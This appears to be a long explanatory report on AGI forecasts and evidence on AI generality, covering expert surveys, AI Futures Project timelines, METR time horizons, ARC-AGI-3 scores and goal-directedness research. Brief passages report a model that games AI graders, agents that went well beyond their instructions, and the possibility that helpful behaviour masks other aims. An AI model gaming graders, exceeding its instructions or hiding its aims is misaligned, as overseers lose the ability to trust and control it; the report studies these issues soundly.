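AI Impacts surveys a new group of researchers each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the monthly surveys. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

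Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI, roughly, as AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work. The median answer was 80 per cent in both groups. If this does happen, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

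The 2050 date assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. To get the overall chance by 2050, one has to multiply the two answers:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s, several years after the date people usually quote from this survey.

These products are only rough, because the 80 per cent and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50, 80 and 100 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50, 20 and 90 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each panellist's own answers gives 25, 16 and 90 per cent, and the median of those is 25 per cent. The institute could avoid this problem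 by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

The question also concerns what panellists will agree on. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take another five years to accept it, would answer 2045. For an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, but a panellist who was certain that 23 per cent of her colleagues would choose the scenario might think it had almost no chance of occurring. The institute corrected the error after a critic who writes as titotal pointed it out, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

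The panel's dates are later than the HLMI date, which is surprising. The panel's AGI does not have to do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person, so it should be easier to build in those respects. The panellists also answered 16 months after the researchers, following much more progress. Some of the difference may come from the requirement for a majority to agree, and some from the institute's first question, which lets panellists say that AGI may not arrive this century. The two groups also contain different kinds of people. Because of all these differences, the comparison cannot show whether panellists are more sceptical than researchers about the technology itself.

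The panel's rating of AI's future importance has risen slightly. The institute asks panellists how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11 per cent.

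### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of steps in the automation of AI research. The first step is an "automated coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The standard for an automated coder is lower than it seems. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 new features a year without AI, AI would produce 110 without the engineers, and together they produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the AI counts as an automated coder. But without the engineers, the company's output would still fall by almost two-thirds.

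AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model had a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. By April 2026, one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

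In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the method changed. The model had relied on METR's time horizons for coding tasks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters subtracted 1 and estimated how long the remainder takes to double.

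Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, an uplift of 1.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, and successive doublings raise that remainder to 1, 2, 4 and 8, which correspond to uplifts of 2, 3, 5 and 9. If each doubling takes six months, an uplift of 5 arrives in 18 months and an uplift of 9 in two years. Whether an automated coder needs an uplift of 5 or 9 changes the date by only six months. The doubling time matters more, because if it is a year, an uplift of 5 takes three years instead of 18 months.

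The group changed its dates much more in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the probability of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

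METR's estimate is important evidence because it comes from outside Anthropic. Anthropic itself reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are less opposed than they appear, since METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the lower part of that range is well short of a doubling. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the acceleration from AI is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top, so extrapolations from the two ends would differ greatly.

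Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The size of their revision is another reason for caution. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a few weeks, and a single report was the largest influence on that change. The forecast could move back if METR's next estimate is lower.

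Some sympathetic readers were less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He thought many people had overreacted to METR's report after ignoring similar evidence from the companies for months. But he also thought it was clearly a mistake to dismiss the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as insignificant.

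In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of this kind are badly wrong. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

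Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. The two may differ because Anthropic is ahead of other companies. Alternatively, AI may speed up a company's research considerably while still failing at long tasks, because people can divide the work into short ones. Naam and METR could then both be right about the present, and the forecast for 2027 would depend on whether AI soon learned to do long tasks without people dividing them up.

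### What the forecasts have in common

| What is to arrive | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,580 published AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Full automation of labour: machines could carry out every occupation | The same survey | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
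| The same | Superforecasters questioned by the institute | April to May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Automated coder: a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best humans without AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
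| AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently, and the earliest dates are for the narrowest milestones. An automated coder in 2028, for example, is compatible with HLMI in 2042. But forecasts also differ for similar milestones. AI that could automate all white-collar work would come close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20 per cent, while Lifland and colleagues put the chance of something similar before 2028 at 35 per cent or more.

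Metaculus forecasters have moved their date for the arrival of a "weakly general" system later, while company leaders have moved their dates for AGI earlier. The system must pass a fixed set of tests, and forecasters may expect that one won't be passed for a reason that has little to do with general ability, such as nobody running it. The later date is therefore only weak evidence that progress has slowed.

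None of these questions is about whether a machine will form its own goals, so someone could expect HLMI in 2042 and, without contradiction, expect self-directed AI earlier, later or never.

### Who answers the surveys

About 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the 2023 figure by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26 per cent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 per cent. A similar survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4 per cent.

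A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who do not. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 the team also looked up details about people who did not reply. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely to take part as the average person invited, and those who did take part expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the survey's forecast earlier. Women were also less likely to reply, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate could not change the result much.

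Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and to how it worded its questions about extinction. Grace replied that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer on extinction as everyone else. This dispute is about how dangerous AI will be, and it gives little reason to distrust the survey's forecast dates.

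A better reason for doubt is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the sample. According to the survey report, this is because the companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. People at these companies do seem to expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

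Those figures compare one company's staff with the public, so they do not show how much company and academic researchers differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but the academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. Interviews with 25 people can show that the two groups differ, but they are too few to measure by how much.

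Adding the missing researchers might change the HLMI date less than one would expect. If they made up a tenth of the sample and put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90 per cent, while everyone else put it at 50, the average would be 54 per cent, which would bring the date forward by a few years at most. It is also unclear whether company staff are better judges, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work there. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may already over-represent people optimistic about the field's potential.

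The age of the answers matters at least as much, because the researchers replied in December 2024, before OpenAI released Operator or Anthropic released Claude Code. Their forecast date for HLMI was five years earlier than in the previous survey, and it has probably moved again. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 researchers in a much smaller Cybernews poll in October 2026 thought AGI already existed, which hints at such a shift.

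Grace writes that experts' answers to the survey are inconsistent across different wordings of a question, and vary so much between experts that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She still defends the survey because governments have to act on some guess about AI anyway, and many informed guesses are often better than one that nobody has stated openly.

### How earlier forecasts have done

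In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States when a machine would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. They chose from a short list of intervals, and the median answer was 50 years, which pointed to the early 2020s, when ChatGPT appeared. That forecast was close if adult-level intelligence means holding a conversation, but too early if it means being able to do most human work.

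Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 expected the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 per cent between about 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave a similar date for a much more demanding achievement, which suggests that researchers have become considerably more optimistic about the pace of progress than the dates alone imply.

Revisions offer another test of the forecasts, and it can be applied before 2042. A forecaster who uses evidence well should sometimes move a date earlier and sometimes later. If she could tell today that next year's evidence would make her choose an earlier date, she should choose it now. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three repeat surveys, though only by two years in the first. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers have tended to forecast progress too late.

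Short-term forecasts point the same way. In 2023 researchers gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model. By 2026 companies were already using agents for this sort of work. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the length of the longest software task that any model would complete with 80 per cent reliability on METR's tests by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

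On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only 18 minutes below the experts' median. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which looks late given such fast early progress, though this is only one model's result on one set of tests.

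Forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores do not necessarily underestimate how close AGI is. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared predictions about 2025 with what happened. It found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much of a person's work a system with those scores could do.

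## Evidence on how general current systems are

If AI progress were narrow, training a model on one kind of task would bring little improvement on others. Researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI, as the AGI Society pointed out when it reviewed the claims about GPT-6 Astra. Instead, researchers have measured parts of generality, such as how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, how many human abilities it has, and how long a task it can finish.

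### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover what each key does and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar conventions, such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

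The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, though not necessarily that each person can solve all of them. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the foundation's records of play to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

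People who finish a game can score well below 100 per cent because the score depends on efficiency. For each level a player completes, it is, in outline:

(actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the player needed)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 actions scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and levels the model never finishes score zero. A total of 62.7 per cent could therefore mean either that a model finished every level but needed about 26 per cent more actions than people, or that it matched people on some levels and failed the others.

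When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

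### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's better-known figure, 99.9 per cent, comes from the same games but a different harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets a model keep notes from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning that led to them.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move, and that the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps Astra's reasoning and summarises its old moves.

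The Provider Adapter's features mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol got that score on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 on the same harness.

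ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, so in this respect the Provider Adapter makes the model's situation more like theirs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the objection that Astra's top score depended on proprietary software. It did, but the software manages memory and contains no advice about the games.

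Harnesses that do contain such advice are much less informative. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game they had not seen, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

### What the games can and cannot show

Astra's efficiency surprised the test's designers, who had expected even a model that solved a game to need more exploration than a person. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. While playing, it invented a shorthand for the rules and its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms.

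Some of this skill may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation thinks developers' models had seen a lot of material resembling its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the correct colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company could still train one on thousands of other invented games.

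Unlike most work, the games also have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming" Astra is AGI. It lists "goal-setting" among the skills involved, but the player only has to find the winning condition that a designer chose. The prompt also states that the model's goal is to win. A high score is evidence that a model can learn in unfamiliar surroundings, but not that it forms its own goals.

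Across the 55 games behind these scores, Astra's best run cost about $475 per game on the Standard harness and $340 on the Provider Adapter. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. On this task, at least, Astra does not meet any definition of AGI that requires machines to be cheaper than people.

### Ten human abilities

A model could excel at unfamiliar games and still be unable to remember last week's conversation. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the whole range of human cognition. They define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

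Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower skills. A system that earned all 100 points would be AGI under their definition. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on working out an unstated rule.

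| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained points in seven of the ten abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress is narrow. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Typical tasks in this part of the test are to describe the main conflict in a film the model watched last weekend, or to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Developers can partly compensate by putting a long record of past work into the model's input. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds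 "capability contortions" and argues that they become too expensive and unreliable for jobs that take days or weeks.

Adding up the points can hide a weakness like this. A model that could store no memories but got full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent, though it would be useless for many jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a total in which strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of averaging them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That seems too harsh for a model that can do so much, and Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

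The scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used the 2025 figures. Later models would presumably gain points for reasoning and vision, but GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's much better mathematics could not earn it any more points.

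Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) with Laura Hiscott. In it, he gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model that scores more than 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A model needs some ability to store memories to score above 90 per cent, so the forecast depends on progress in continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering should close the other gaps. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

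Burnell and colleagues consider both this score and Chollet's tests too limited because they do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Burnell and colleagues also write that few good tests exist for attention, learning, social cognition or a system's ability to monitor its own thinking, so their own proposed comparison would currently leave out much of what people do.

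### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI takes a different approach to breadth with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many existing benchmarks into one number for each model. A simple average would not work, because a new model may have taken only hard tests and an old one only easy tests. The index therefore estimates each model's capability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* together, so that the expected score is:

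1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests.

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. The units have no meaning outside the index, so Astra's 11 per cent higher score does not mean that it is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

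Whether progress has sped up recently depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is much harder to make if one also counts Anthropic's unreleased models, as METR did when it estimated the company's pace.

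A single index of benchmark scores is useful only if models that do better on some benchmarks usually do better on others. To the extent that they do, a rise in the index is evidence of general improvement. But the index does not measure abilities that the benchmarks leave out, and two models with the same score may have very different weaknesses.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Most of the tests described so far are short, whereas a job can take weeks. METR gives models software tasks of many lengths and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each model, it then fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

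probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here, *t* is the time a person would need, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because a task of that length gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. The model may take only minutes on the same task.

Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 0.85. The model would succeed at 91 per cent of one-hour tasks, 76 per cent of four-hour tasks and 24 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be just over three hours. An employer who cannot tolerate many failures should pay more attention to the 80 per cent horizon than to the 16-hour figure.

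The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR moved to a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem when he reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a constant doubling time for horizons does not mean that models' underlying ability has grown at a constant rate.

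### Why METR distrusts the longest readings

The best models are almost too capable for the test to measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

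To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If a model passes almost everything, curves with very different horizons fit its results about equally well. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. In May, it therefore listed the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks.

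METR has since added longer tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He took these figures from another news report, so they deserve less confidence than METR's own.

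### From sixteen hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, so the 16-hour horizon in the May reading would have to double about 3.4 times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that would take about 14 months, until mid-2027. At seven months per doubling, the pace METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, it would take 24 months, until spring 2028. If models can already do a 40-hour week's work and the doubling time is 3.6 months, they would reach a one-month horizon in about seven months.

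Reaching a one-month horizon on schedule would not by itself amount to AGI. The model would still fail half of month-long tasks, and if its success rate fell with task length along the same curve as before, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 33 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so results on them are little evidence of how well a model could teach or nurse.

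A month-long task also differs from a month in a job. The person assigning a task can tell the model everything it needs to know at the start, whereas an employee may have to notice for herself that the original plan has become pointless. A model that lacks continual learning could also finish many month-long projects without getting any better at them.

### Real work

Real work often has no answer that a program can check. Faisal reports that METR's November update also covered open-ended work that needs judgement, and that no model met the standard on that work. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's systems have improved more slowly at the company's real tasks than benchmark trends suggest.

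In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These judges knew the questions unusually well, though they may have favoured their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the agents could evidently carry out experiments without being able to turn them into research that specialists would accept.

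The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, covers more kinds of work. It tests agents on complete freelance projects, such as product animations and architectural plans, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at the time succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects. That result predates all 2026 models, so it is a baseline for measuring progress rather than an estimate of what Astra can do.

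OpenAI's own results for Astra are better but uneven. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores do not prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at automating work. But most people can use a computer and very few can do research mathematics, so a person with Astra's scores would be very unusual.

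### Why ability is so uneven

Researchers call this pattern "jagged", and it comes partly from how companies train models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and training can give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, as it can for code.

When people or other models grade the answers, training can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, supported by reactions he collected from other users, but it is the sort of fault one would expect from training with imperfect graders.

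Current models also have weaknesses in perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when shown the pictures. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the change, but the models did much worse. In such cases, poor perception may explain a low reasoning score.

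The lack of continual learning is different because it affects work in every field, and better training data for one field would not fix it.

### Whether "narrow" still fits

Models could still be called "narrow" if each is a large collection of narrow skills, with each skill the product of its own training. *ARC-AGI-3* comes close to this position when it says that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". If so, models should fail at tasks that are really new. Early scores on the games supported this, but Astra's do not, unless its training included so many similar games that none of the tests were new to it. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to rule that out.

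"Narrow", a word people use for chess programs, would be a poor description of current systems, because the same model can now write software, do research mathematics, discuss history and learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. But these systems are not yet AGI in the sense of matching capable people across most cognitive tasks. They remain weak at open-ended judgement and largely lack the ability to learn over months, and most skilled jobs involve both.

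## Evidence on whether current systems direct themselves

A model could overcome every weakness described so far and still do nothing until someone gave it a task. Tests of ability therefore cannot settle whether AI systems direct themselves. Researchers have instead examined how fully models pursue assigned goals, which options they choose, and what they do when given no task. Since July 2026, evidence has also come from incidents in which companies' agents went well beyond their instructions.

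### Pursuing an assigned goal

An agent that fails at a task may lack the necessary ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it, in outline, as:

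(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

All the results are averages. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random actions. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The tests used toy blocks that existed only as text. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is an error of about 0.8 centimetres, which averaging sixteen measurements reduces to about 0.2.

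The researchers estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They asked it to find the height of a single block, with nothing else to do, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's pairs average 17.4 and the model's pairs average 16.8. The model's gain over random pairs is 1.8 centimetres and the simulated builder's is 2.4, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.8 ÷ 2.4, or 0.75.

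Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025 and found that most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. When the researchers told a model to "really go for it", its results improved, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

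The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait. It is also distinct from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers from a plan it was given, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to devise the plan.

A model can score low without pursuing some other goal, because developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the short tests. The results are old, and the agents of 2026 can finish software tasks that take a person days, so they must apply their abilities fairly persistently, at least to software.

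A high score also does not show that the assigned goal is the system's only one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's aims as the system becomes more capable, because being helpful could also serve a different aim. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt, so their results are evidence of the lowest grade of autonomy, carrying out someone else's goal. They do not show whether a model has goals of its own.

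### Who sets the aims in AI research

AI companies give the agents they use for research a lot of freedom to choose sub-goals. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI also said that "people still set our research priorities".

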